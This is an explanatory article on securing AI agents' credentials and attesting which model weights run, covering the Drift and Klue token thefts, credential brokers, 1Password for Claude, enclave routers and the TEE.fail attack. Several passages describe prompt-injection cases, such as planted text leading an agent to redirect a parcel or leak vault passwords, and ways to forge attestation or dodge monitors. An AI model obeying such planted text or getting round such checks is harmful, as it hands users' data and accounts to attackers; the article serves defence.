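In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy customer records from companies that used Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for answering website visitors. Many Drift customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support tickets. Each connection used a token that gave Drift access to that customer's Salesforce account, and Salesloft held the tokens.

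According to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers got into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a site that stores source code, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either place, or why the tokens were in the AWS systems. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), from the security firm SpecterOps, argues that most customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved Salesforce app. But anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud could also get into those customers' Salesforce accounts.

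Google's report on the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce to 8–18 August. The attackers counted the records in each account, exported large numbers of them and searched the results for passwords and for keys to other services. They also used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That figure includes every organization known to be exposed, whether or not a theft was confirmed.

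According to Cloudflare's (2025) timeline, the attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next few days they studied how the company organized its support cases and how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they copied the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Some customers had pasted credentials into their support tickets, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

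Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. The attackers had taken Cloudflare's data three days earlier, and Cloudflare didn't learn of the theft until 23 August. Revoking Drift's tokens had no effect on other credentials in the stolen records. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni says these stay valid until each customer replaces them. The article also cites a report that extortionists used data from the Drift thefts against the food delivery company Grubhub, which confirmed a breach in January 2026.

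The attackers took the tokens from storage, and none of these accounts describes an attack on Drift's language model. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not have prevented the theft.

### What could have stopped the stolen tokens

One defence that worked was accepting connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that this stopped someone from using a stolen Drift token to access the identity company's Salesforce account. Few companies have this defence. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that it is laborious to set up and needs help from every vendor involved, and many online services don't offer the option.

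Okta also recommends DPoP, which it sells support for. If Salesforce had required tokens bound to a key, the attackers would have needed Drift's private keys as well as the tokens. They could have copied both if Salesloft had stored the keys as ordinary files beside the tokens. If Salesloft had instead kept the keys in hardware that can't export them, the attackers would have had to send their requests through Drift's own systems.

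Attackers sometimes have that kind of access. In June 2026, a similar theft hit Klue, a market research platform that connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), the attackers entered with a credential for an abandoned prototype, then added code to Klue's servers that collected customers' tokens. The attackers could not have used key-bound tokens away from Klue's servers, but they might still have had the servers sign requests on their behalf.

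### Where an agent's key can leak

Drift's tokens leaked from storage, but an agent's credentials can also escape by entering the model's context, a route that doesn't exist for ordinary programs. This happens if a developer writes a key into the system prompt, a user types it into the chat, or a tool returns a file that contains it. For example, a coding agent that can run shell commands may open a settings file to find out why a program won't start, and the agent program then adds the whole file, keys included, to the conversation.

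Once a key is in the model's context, planted text can get the model to put the key in an email or web address, even if the developer has told it to keep the key secret. Kasselman and colleagues' rule against giving the model any credential is meant to prevent this.

| Where the key can leak | How it leaks | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | A prompt, a user or a tool result includes it | A separate program adds the credential after the model has written its request |
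| Configuration files and environment variables | Malware, a backup or the agent's own tools read them | Short-lived credentials that the program receives when it starts |
| Logs | A program records whole requests | Short lifetimes, and tokens bound to a key |
| Intermediaries | A proxy ends the TLS connection and reads the request | Signatures instead of secrets, or a proxy inside an enclave |
| Process memory | Someone who controls the machine reads it | Signing keys that stay inside security hardware |

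Malware that steals saved credentials from infected computers now takes credentials for AI services too. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that the resulting files contain API keys and session tokens. A session token shows that its owner has already logged in, so a thief who copies one can get into the account without the password or the code from the owner's phone.

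### Credential brokers and security hardware

A credential broker is a program that holds keys on an agent's behalf and adds them to outgoing requests. Suppose the retailer's support agent uses the courier's API key to look up parcels:

1. The model outputs a request for the tool `find_parcel` with the order number 4417.
2. The agent program sends the broker the request `GET /parcels/4417`, with no key.
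3. The broker checks that this agent may send this type of request to this address.
4. The broker adds the API key and sends the request to the courier.
5. The broker passes the courier's answer back, after removing any copy of the key.

The agent program could add the key itself without passing it to the model. That is enough if the agent has only a few fixed tools. But an agent that can run shell commands can usually read any file its program can read, so the broker has to run under a different user account or on a different machine.

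The broker also has to be well protected, because it holds many keys in one place. Drift likewise stored many customers' tokens together, and one break-in exposed the accounts of hundreds of companies.

Security hardware can hold private keys more safely. It may be a chip in the machine or a separate device, and its interface is roughly:

```
GenerateKey()      returns a reference number and the public key
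Sign(number, m)    returns a signature over the message m
```

The hardware has no command that returns the private key. When the support agent opens a mutual TLS connection or makes a DPoP proof, it requests a signature from the hardware. An attacker who reads the agent's memory finds only the reference number, which is useless on another machine. But while the attacker controls the agent, the hardware will sign whatever the agent submits.

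This doesn't work for an API key. The agent or the broker has to send the key itself with every request, so the key is in some program's memory each time. The hardware helps only if the service accepts signatures instead.

### A one-hour credential and a 90-day key

Suppose that a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its life, nobody revokes it, and it lasts until its expiry date. On average the thief can use it for half its lifetime:

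| | One-hour credential | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left for a thief | 30 minutes | 45 days |
| Longest time left | 1 hour | 90 days |
| Chance that it still works a week after a log recorded it | None | 92% |

The last row shows where short lifetimes help most. Somebody may find a credential in an old log, backup or forgotten file weeks after it was saved there. A one-hour credential has expired by then, while a 90-day key probably still works. Klue traced its abandoned credential to a pilot project in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* (2026), and the credential still worked in June 2026. A 90-day key from 2022 would have expired by the spring of 2023.

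A short token lifetime protects much less against a thief who works quickly. Half an hour is almost nine times as long as the attackers needed to export Cloudflare's support cases. A half-hour limit would still have made their preparations harder, because they visited the account on several different days and would have needed a new token each time.

They may have been able to get one with the refresh tokens they had also stolen. The attackers who breached Klue did make new tokens. They queried Salesforce for almost a day and in one case sent about a thousand requests in 15 minutes, according to findings by the security company ReliaQuest reported in the Russian magazine Хакер's *ИБ-компании пострадали от взлома аналитической платформы Klue* (2026). A one-hour credential is therefore little better than a 90-day key if the agent renews it with a secret stored alongside it. Renewal has to depend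 on something a thief can't carry away, such as a key in security hardware or SPIRE's check of where the program is running.

Frequent renewal also has a drawback, because an agent with one-hour credentials stops working soon after the system that issues them fails. Many outside services still offer only long-lived keys. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing secrets weekly for the services connected to its Salesforce account.

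### 1Password for Claude

Websites that ask for a password are a harder case, because the agent has to fill in a login page that it can also read. In July 2026, 1Password, which makes a password manager, released a tool for this that works with Anthropic's Claude on Macs.

Suppose Priya asks Claude to download last month's invoice from `tape.example`, and the site asks for a login. According to 1Password's security documentation, the process runs as follows:

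1. **Pairing.** Before first use, 1Password checks the code signature on the Claude desktop app to confirm that Anthropic published it. Priya then approves the connection.
2. **Session keys.** When Claude starts a new session, the app gives 1Password an identifier for it, and 1Password creates keys for that session. Every later request has to prove possession of them.
3. **Request.** Claude asks for a login for `tape.example` and can add a short reason. 1Password treats all of this as an unverified claim and uses it only to find matching logins.
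4. **Approval.** 1Password shows Priya the request. She can approve it with her fingerprint, choose a different login or refuse.
5. **Filling.** The 1Password app sends the login, encrypted, to its own browser extension. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page's address matches the one saved with the login, then fills in the form and submits it.
6. **Return.** If the login succeeds, Claude continues on the signed-in page. If it fails, the extension clears the form before Claude resumes reading.

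The extension keeps the approved login encrypted and only in memory. It deletes the login when the task ends, when the browser closes or after nine hours, whichever comes first. Claude receives the login's title, the username and the saved web addresses.

1Password's announcement, *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026), and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* both state that credentials never enter the model or its memory. Both companies are describing their own product. The design makes the claim plausible, but it depends partly on Anthropic's app, which has to stop reading the page in step 5. 1Password also acknowledges that after pairing it relies on the app to represent its sessions accurately, and that malware running under Priya's account could interfere with the process.

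The design identifies the agent more precisely to 1Password than to the website. 1Password can verify that the request came from an app published by Anthropic and from one particular session. However, the code signature covers only the app on Priya's computer, not the model on Anthropic's servers. The website, `tape.example`, receives Priya's username and password as if she had typed them herself.

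### Routers inside enclaves

Keys can still reach the model's context by accident, for example when a coding agent opens a file that contains them. The agent then sends them to the AI company, often through a router, a service that offers models from several AI companies at one address and handles the billing. Because the agent's TLS connection terminates at the router, the router can read the whole conversation and change the model's output before the agent receives it.

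Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, assume that the attacker is the router's operator, who controls the machine, its software and its network traffic. They consider four attacks. The operator can rewrite a tool call so that a coding agent runs a different command. The operator can swap a software package's name for that of a malicious lookalike. The operator can also make either change only after a chosen trigger, such as a particular keyword, so that tests of the router find nothing wrong. The fourth attack is to search the conversation for passwords and keys. Xie and colleagues assume that the AI company, its model and the enclave hardware are trustworthy, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

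Their system, AEGIS, puts the part of the router that handles conversations inside an enclave and leaves logins, billing and the choice of account outside. It works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the enclave program's source code and a signed record of its digest, and adds the record to a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. The client reviews the code, builds the program and checks that the digest matches. It saves this digest.
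3. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's machine sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation that includes the digest of its software, the random number and a digest of its TLS certificate.
4. The client's program checks the attestation's signature and compares the contents:

```
software digest     = the digest saved in step 2
random number       = the number sent in step 3
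certificate digest  = H(certificate on this connection)
```

5. If any check fails, the client sends nothing. Otherwise it sends the request.
6. The operator's software outside the enclave chooses an AI company and an account, and supplies the key for that account. The enclave looks up the company's address in its own fixed list, so the operator can't redirect the conversation.
7. The enclave forwards the request and returns the response without changing either. It reports only billing and status details, such as the amount of text processed, to the operator.

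Other enclave-based routers also produce attestations, but their clients check them only after sending the conversation, according to Xie and colleagues. If the check fails, the operator may already have the client's keys.

AEGIS protects keys inside the conversation, but not the keys the router uses. The operator issues the key the client uses to log in to the router and supplies the AI company's key in step 6, so the operator knows both.

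To measure the delay, Xie and colleagues replaced the AI company with a local stand-in that answered immediately:

| What they measured | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Small request, same relay program outside an enclave | 3.7 ms |
| Small request, AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| 1 MB request, AEGIS | 52 ms |
| 4 MB request, AEGIS | 183 ms |

Opening a verified session takes another 12 milliseconds. Half of all requests to real AI companies took about a second or more, so most users wouldn't notice the difference.

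All four attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS to block these specific attacks, so the result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The client also has to trust the code review in step 2. The code to review is only 851 lines long, and in a small trial with ten planted flaws, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

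The operator can still observe the size and timing of the encrypted messages, and Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed text from such patterns. They suggest padding the messages to a uniform size, but haven't built this into AEGIS.

### Keys that an agent can use but not read

Suppose an outsider plants a message in a delivery note, and the support agent's model responds with a request for the courier to redirect parcel 4417 to another address. AEGIS delivers the model's tool call to the agent unchanged, because the operator didn't tamper with it. The broker then adds the API key, or the security hardware signs the request if the courier uses signatures instead. The courier receives a properly authenticated request, and the outsider gets the parcel without learning the key.

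Attacks of this kind have worked on real products. The Decoder reports that researchers tricked a browser agent into opening its owner's password vault and sending them the passwords.

Requiring the user's approval prevents some of this. If planted text on `tape.example` leads Claude to open Priya's online bank, 1Password asks her to approve the bank login, and she has good reason to refuse. But she has already approved the login for `tape.example`, so a misled Claude could order 500 rolls of tape there without another prompt from 1Password. 1Password says what the agent does after signing in depends on the agent's own safeguards.

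To catch the order, the agent program or the shop would have to ask the user to approve the purchase itself. The prompt should show the amount and delivery address from the actual order, because planted text may also have influenced the model's description of it. People soon tire of such prompts, as Supabase expected its own users to. Approval is therefore most useful for actions that are rare and could cause large losses, such as large orders or changes of address.

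Narrow permissions don't depend on anyone's attention. If the support agent's key to the courier's service only allows it to look up parcels, the courier will refuse to redirect a parcel, whatever the model requests. The same limits apply to anyone who steals the key. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare advised companies to give outside apps only the access they need. A chat agent that passes on visitors' questions may need to create support cases, but it probably doesn't need to export all of them.

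A service can also limit how much data each credential may retrieve. The retailer's support agent might need 50 parcel records an hour. At that limit, the thousand requests that the Klue attackers sent in 15 minutes would take 20 hours, giving the courier time to notice and revoke the key.

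## Attesting which weights and software are running

Narrow permissions apply to every caller, whatever model it uses, but some service operators also want to restrict which models callers use. Suppose a hospital has tested a model that drafts discharge letters. A software vendor runs this model in an agent, which fetches patients' notes from the hospital's records service. The hospital wants the service to refuse the agent if the vendor switches to an untested model. A SPIFFE certificate identifies the vendor's program but not the model's weights. Attestation can identify both if the vendor runs the model on hardware that supports it.

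### From a weights file to a TLS key

In the simplest case, the agent program and the model run in the same enclave. The hospital admits them as follows:

1. **Software.** The vendor's machine loads the agent program into the enclave. The processor computes a digest of the program, called its measurement, which the program can't change.
2. **Weights.** The program reads the weights into the enclave's memory and computes their digest.
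3. **Key pair.** The program generates a key pair. The private key never leaves the enclave.
4. **Challenge.** The program asks the records service for a fresh random number.
5. **Report.** The program combines the public key, the weights digest and the random number into one digest. The hardware signs it together with the software measurement:

```
report data = H(public key ‖ weights digest ‖ random number)
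report      = Sign(hardware's key, software measurement ‖ report data)
```

6. **Check.** The records service receives the report, the public key and the weights digest. It verifies the hardware's signature, recomputes the report data, and looks for the software measurement and the weights digest in its lists of approved values.
7. **Connection.** If everything matches, the service accepts this public key for mutual TLS, perhaps for the next hour.

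When the agent opens a connection, the handshake proves that it holds the private key, and the attestation report ties that key to the measured program and weights.

The hardware measures only the program, which supplies the digest of the weights. The hospital can trust this digest because the approved code computes it from the weights it runs. A program that submitted the digest of the approved weights while running others would have a different measurement from the approved code.

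The report has to include the enclave's public key as well as the random number. Otherwise an impostor with an untested model could forward the hospital's random number to a genuine enclave, collect the report and submit it with the impostor's own public key. With the enclave's public key in the report, the impostor would also need the enclave's private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls designs that include only a random number weak.

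Such a report covers every connection that uses the key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a report that covers only one connection. The report includes a digest of the server's key-exchange value from that connection's handshake, and the client compares it with the value it received.

### Who the hospital relies on

Each link in the chain depends on the one before it:

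```
chip maker → hardware's key → report → agent program → weights digest

→ public key → TLS connection
```

| Party | What the hospital relies on it for |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | Hardware that isolates the enclave's memory and signs only true reports |
| Developer of the agent program | Code that measures the weights it runs and keeps the private key inside |
| Whoever reviews and builds the program | A match between the approved measurement and the reviewed source code |
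| Whoever tests the model | A match between the approved weights digest and the tested weights |

If the hospital pays another company to check the reports, it relies on that company too. The hospital doesn't need to trust the cloud operator's software, although the operator can still switch the machine off. Physical access is a greater concern, because researchers have used it to extract signing keys from current hardware.

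Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which adds another chip maker to the chain of trust. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual protected virtual machines shield the main processor's memory but leave GPU memory exposed to the cloud operator. The GPU therefore needs its own protected mode and attestation.

### Signing each answer

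In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a system in which an enclave attests both the model and each of its answers. They designed it for people who don't trust one another or the server. In one of their examples, Alice holds a confidential note about a smoker with chest pain, and Bob wants to know whether the symptoms fit stable angina. The model reads the note inside the enclave and answers Bob without revealing the note to him.

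The enclave issues three signed statements, which in simplified form are:

```
model measurement   σ_M   = Sign(H(weights), nonce)
input commitment    σ_in  = Sign(H(input), nonce)
proof of inference  σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)
```

The nonce is a random number from the person checking, and π is the system prompt. The model measurement covers the base weights and any adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes a model for one task. The input commitment uses a digest to fix the contents of Alice's note. The proof of inference contains both earlier statements, so a change to the weights, the note, the prompt or the answer would change the proof's digest.

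Bob can check the signature and recompute the digests of everything he knows, including the answer. He can't recompute the digest of Alice's note, but she can confirm it. If the system prompt is secret, its owner has to publish a digest for Bob to compare.

Duddu and He write that the digests reveal nothing about private inputs. That is a fair assumption for a long note but not for a date of birth, because someone could hash every possible date until one matched. The input commitment as written contains no secret random value to prevent this.

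They tested the system on an Intel server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| | Ministral-8B | gemma-2-9b | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the weights digest, once at start-up | 58.4 s | 65.1 s | 59.1 s |
| Answering one question | 1.9 s | 3.2 s | 2.2 s |

Hashing time grows with the size of the file, so at the same speed a model ten times larger would need about ten minutes. The program reuses the digest for every later answer.

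In the question-answering task, measuring and signing with the hardware added 0.07–0.13% to the running time. This fell to 0.003–0.005% when the enclave generated its own signing key, had the hardware attest that key once, and signed everything afterwards with it. The percentages are so low partly because each run also included a filter for leaked secrets, which took 8.6 seconds per answer and another 29.4 seconds if it had to rewrite the answer. In a task where two parties compared private sets, measuring and hardware signing took 9–11 milliseconds per party, a small part of the time the model needs.

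One hardware signature can also cover several answers. For four parties, the enclave computes a digest *L* of each party's question and answer and signs only the top of a tree:

```
root = H( H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D) )
```

Party C receives its own digest, `L_D` and `H(L_A, L_B)`. It can recompute the root from these without learning what the others asked.

### Digest A and digest B

Suppose the vendor combines an openly available base model with an adapter trained on the hospital's letter style. The most common kind of adapter is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. The agent program computes one digest for the pair:

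```
H( H(base weights) ‖ H(March adapter) ) = A = 7c41...
H( H(base weights) ‖ H(June adapter) )  = B = e09d...
```

The hospital tested the March version and put A on its list. In June the vendor retrains the adapter to handle new drug names and restarts the agent. The base model, the program and the vendor are the same, but the report now contains B, and the records service refuses the key.

A tiny correction and a completely different adapter both produce an unrelated digest, so the hospital can't judge from B how much the June version has changed, and the refusal doesn't mean that version is worse. The hospital has to test the new version and add B to the list.

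An adapter can greatly change how well a model performs a task. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) trained an adapter to extract booking details from conversations about hotels and restaurants. On a GPU, the model with the adapter got every detail right in 62% of 400 conversations. The same base model without the adapter, but with three worked examples in its prompt, did so in 14.25%. A service that checked a digest of only the base weights would accept both versions.

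Li and colleagues ran their adapter service inside Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. The adapter's owner doesn't want to reveal the adapter, and the client doesn't want to reveal the conversation. Each of them checks the service separately before sending it anything secret. The report data is a digest of these fields:

```
protocol, random number, TLS public key, session, role, service name, boot log digest
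```

The role is either client or owner, so nobody can use a check made for one in place of the other. Any program can claim a name, so the checker uses the service name only to look up the approved measurements. Li and colleagues modified the program but kept its name, and separately changed the machine's start-up settings. Both versions failed the check before the owner sent the adapter's key or the client sent any text.

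They also found two ways a correct digest could be misleading. In one test, they replaced the base weights on disk after the program had checked them. A program that reopened the file ran the replacement, and all 180 outputs changed. A program that used the checked bytes still in memory produced the original output all 180 times. Storing the files in a read-only image also solved the problem.

In the other test they loaded the correct adapter but set its strength to zero. All 144 outputs matched those of the model without an adapter. A digest of the adapter file therefore doesn't prove that the adapter is in use. The approved program must also fix the strength, as Li and colleagues' final service does.

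Their service added about 0.94% to the running time of a model with 0.6 billion parameters on ordinary processors. The baseline also ran inside TDX, so this figure excludes any slowdown from TDX itself. Duddu and He cite earlier measurements of enclave slowdown below 7%. Opening a connection took 0.139 seconds, about half of it for attestation.

The hardware check also required a choice of policy, because the cloud machine reported that its platform software was out of date and a strict policy refused it every time. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments under a policy that accepted the outdated version. A hospital would face the same choice whenever its vendor's cloud provider was late with an update.

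### A known model can still be unsafe

Attestation identifies software but does not show that it is safe. For example, Duddu and He ran unmodified models inside the enclave, where attestation could have confirmed the exact weights, and sent them questions designed to extract private text. Two of the three models revealed it every time, and the third did so 57% of the time. Extra training and the leak filter reduced word-for-word leaks to about 1%, but the attestation measurements would have been equally valid before and after these changes.

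The hospital's list of digests is therefore only as good as its tests. If the vendor keeps the weights secret, the hospital may not be able to run the tests it wants. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, observes that the customer then learns only that something with a certain digest is running. He proposes to run the tests inside an enclave too:

1. The vendor gives its secret weights to a testing program in an enclave. Anyone can inspect this program's code.
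2. The program computes the digest of the weights and runs a published set of tests. One might measure how often the model follows planted instructions.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the testing program's measurement and a digest of the results.
4. The hospital compares the weights digest in this report with the one in the running agent's report.

```
test report:   testing program,  H(A, test settings, score)
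agent report:  agent program,    H(public key, A, random number)
```

If both contain A, the hospital knows that the model behind the agent achieved that score, even though the hospital has never had the weights. A retrained adapter would produce B, and the vendor would have to repeat the tests.

Imamura has built only part of this. His prototype checks a Python script with Bandit, a program that looks for common security mistakes, and produces the signed result. The version for secret weights is a sketch and would need a protected GPU. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists precedents for the idea in earlier systems that use enclaves to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or safety scores.

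A vendor could run twenty tests and show the hospital only the best result, so Imamura recommends that customers specify which tests they require. He also suggests running the testing program on a neutral company's machines, since a vendor with physical access to the hardware would have a motive and an opportunity to forge a result. If the chip maker later withdraws trust in the hardware's software version because of a flaw, the vendor has to rerun the tests.

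A good score describes the model's behaviour only on those tests, so the hospital still has to decide whether they resemble the notes and requests the agent will handle.

### What a start-up digest misses

The hospital now knows which weights and program the agent started with. But the model's output also depends on things that can change while the weights digest stays at A:

- **Context.** A patient's note may contain planted instructions, like customer 2093's message to the billing agent.
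- **Memory.** The agent may save notes from one session and read them in another.
- **Tools.** The agent program may connect to a new tool server after it starts. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that even an agent in an enclave can silently acquire tools.
- **Sampling settings.** A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and settings such as temperature control how often the program picks an unlikely one. The program can change them with every request.

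The approved program could hard-code some of these, for example by refusing new tools and using one temperature, and the software measurement would then cover them. For anything that has to vary, the program can compute a digest for each request and sign it with the attested key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a similar check. Just before each run, a monitor compares the model, the tools' code and a digest of the system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses the run if anything differs. The monitor has run only in a simulation, without signed hardware reports, and it doesn't recheck other agents that the request reaches later.

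| What varies | What the program can measure per request | What the hospital may learn | When the hospital has to approve again |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its digest | The vendor's prompt, if the hospital wants to read it before approving | After every edit |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and local code, but not code on other companies' servers | Which other services the agent uses | After every new or changed tool |
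| Sampling settings | Their exact values | Almost nothing | When a value leaves the approved range |
| Context | A digest of the full text | Nothing from a digest of a long text, everything if it asks for the text itself | It can't approve in advance, because every text is new |
| Memory | A digest of the saved notes | The same, possibly including details from other hospitals | It can't approve in advance, because the notes keep changing |

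Computing these digests takes little time. A digest of the context doesn't reveal whether the context contains planted instructions, but after an incident an investigator can use it to check whether the conversation the vendor hands over is the one that led to the request.

The hospital could read the context beforehand to judge it, but the context may include information about other people. A second model inside the enclave could instead read it and send the hospital only a verdict. Duddu and He's leak filter works this way. It caught between 75% and 98% of real leaks, depending on the model and the task. They didn't test detection of planted instructions, which is a different problem.

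Re-approval mostly takes up people's time. If the vendor updates its program every week, its adapter every month and its system prompt every working day, the hospital has more than 300 versions a year to approve. Using a separate digest for each part makes the lists shorter. Suppose the vendor uses two versions of the program, three adapters and four prompts at once. A single digest over all three parts would have 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible values, while separate digests need only 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 entries. However, with separate digests the hospital would also admit combinations that nobody had tested.

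The hardware and basic software change less often than the agents, so Omega, a system that Bodea and colleagues built, measures these stable parts once and reuses the result. Each new report then covers only the parts that change. Omega also combines the digests of an agent's model, adapter and prompts into one attested identity, and records the inputs and context behind each output in a log designed to reveal tampering. Starting a separate protected virtual machine would take about 18 seconds per agent, so Omega runs many agents inside one.

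The start-up digest can also go out of date for the weights themselves if they run outside protected memory. The enclaves on phones, for example, are often too small for a language model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, hide a watermark in each layer of such a model, meaning a pattern that only the enclave can check. While the model is running, the enclave repeatedly copies a few random layers and looks for the watermark. If an attacker has replaced *t* of *L* layers and each check covers *k* of them, then

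```
chance of escaping one check = C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)
```

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 32 layers, four of them replaced and four checked each time, the attacker escapes one check with a probability of 57%, but escapes ten in a row only about 0.4% of the time. The phone's maker can have the check run every 50 words or so for sensitive uses, or less often to save time. The system also watches for changes to the model's memory, such as an added adapter, but this depends on a trustworthy operating system.

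### Proof to a user and proof to a tool

In most of this research, the person checking the report is about to send private data to a model. The hospital's records service, by contrast, receives a request and has to determine which model produced it.

| Work | Who checks | What they check | What the researchers ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and He | People who supply data or questions, or an outside auditor | The model service | Three models on Intel and NVIDIA hardware |
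| Li and colleagues | The client and the adapter's owner | The model service | One small model on Intel hardware |
| Imamura | Anyone who relies on secret software | The software and its test results | The testing step, on a Python script |
| Bodea and colleagues | The user who submits a task | The agent and its platform | A prototype on AMD and NVIDIA hardware |

None of them tested a tool that checks its caller's model. The cryptography is much the same in both directions, since a TLS client can present an attested key just as a server can. *PRA-TLS* (2026), for instance, is about attesting a client application. But a model service can publish one set of digests for all its users, whereas a popular tool would have to keep a list of approved programs and weights for every company whose agents call it.

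The tool also connects to the agent program, which is often on a different machine from the model. If the vendor rents its model from an AI company, two enclaves have to take part:

1. The AI company's enclave sends the agent program a report with the weights digest A and the public key for its TLS connection.
2. The agent program checks this report and accepts model output only over that connection.
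3. The agent program sends the hospital its own report, which includes A.

The hospital can rely on A because it has approved the agent program's code, which rejects output from any other model. The hospital could also ask for the AI company's report and check it directly. The two enclaves may use different makes of hardware. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system that lets enclaves on Intel and AMD processors verify each other.

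This arrangement requires the AI company to run its model in an enclave and issue such reports. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* states that models rented over the internet usually come without enclave evidence. A vendor using such a model can attest only its agent program, so the hospital still can't check the weights.

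## TEE.fail and the extraction of attestation keys

The hospital trusts an attestation report because only genuine hardware should be able to sign one. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted a signing key from an Intel server and used it to sign false reports, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). They named the attack TEE.fail, after "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave.

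*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack using a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the data passing through, so the attacker has to be able to open the machine. The attacker also needs control of its operating system. The paper describes the equipment as within reach of a hobbyist. The second-hand parts cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put a comparable set-up at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack.

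### Why encrypted memory leaks

An enclave's data leaves the processor whenever the program writes to memory, so the processor encrypts it first. On current Intel and AMD servers the result depends on three things:

```
ciphertext = Encrypt(secret key, memory address, data)
```

This encryption is deterministic. As long as the key stays the same, equal data at the same address gives equal ciphertext. Suppose the hospital's agent reads three patients' notes and each time records at address 5000 whether the patient is allergic to penicillin:

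```
first patient    8c1f...
second patient   27ea...
third patient    8c1f...
```

Someone who records the memory traffic can't decrypt these lines, but can tell that the first and third patients have the same answer. If they know the first patient's answer, they also know the third's.

A private key can leak in a similar way. A program computing a signature reads values from a table in memory, and secret numbers in the calculation determine which ones. Chuang and colleagues matched the encrypted reads to entries in the table, recovered the secret numbers and worked out the key. On Intel's hardware, they needed to record only one signature.

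Intel's older enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they protected at most 512 MB of memory. Server enclaves had to cover up to 1 TB, and Intel gave up some protection to reach that size.

### The keys the researchers recovered

The most valuable key was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Each server has its own PCK, and Intel issues a certificate for it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, explain how a report depends on it:

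```
Intel's certificate → server's PCK → attestation key → report
```

An Intel enclave holds the PCK and uses it to certify attestation keys created by another Intel enclave. Once Chuang and colleagues had the PCK, they could certify their own attestation key and sign any report for TDX or SGX, Intel's enclaves for single programs. Intel's system rated the server they attacked as "UpToDate", its fully trusted status, so even the strict policy that rejected Li and colleagues' cloud machine would have accepted the server's reports.

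On AMD's hardware, the researchers recovered a different kind of key, extracting signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 server chips, prevents the host's software from reading even the encrypted memory, but it doesn't protect against a device that records the memory traffic directly.

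### A forged report for the hospital

Suppose the software vendor wants to save money by running a cheaper, untested model. It extracts the PCK from a server in its own office, creates an attestation key and signs this report:

```
software measurement = the approved agent program's
report data          = H(vendor's public key ‖ A ‖ hospital's random number)
report               = Sign(vendor's attestation key, both of the above)
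```

The vendor knows the approved measurement and the weights digest A from its earlier, accurate reports. The hospital's random number doesn't help, because the vendor signs a new report for each one. The records service finds an approved program, approved weights and a valid chain of signatures back to Intel, so it accepts the vendor's public key for mutual TLS. The agent behind that key can then run any model outside any enclave, and the vendor can copy all the patient notes the agent fetches.

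The vendor could also extract the agent's TLS key instead of the attestation key, as Chuang and colleagues did with the OpenSSL keys. The approved program would then produce a genuine report, and a different program would connect using the approved program's key. Asking for a new key and report every hour wouldn't prevent this if the vendor can extract each new key.

### How the attack reaches Nvidia's GPUs

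Nvidia's GPUs sign attestation reports with their own keys. Chuang and colleagues passed the attestation check without extracting one of these keys, by presenting a GPU report from another computer as their own. Their workload ran without any enclave protection.

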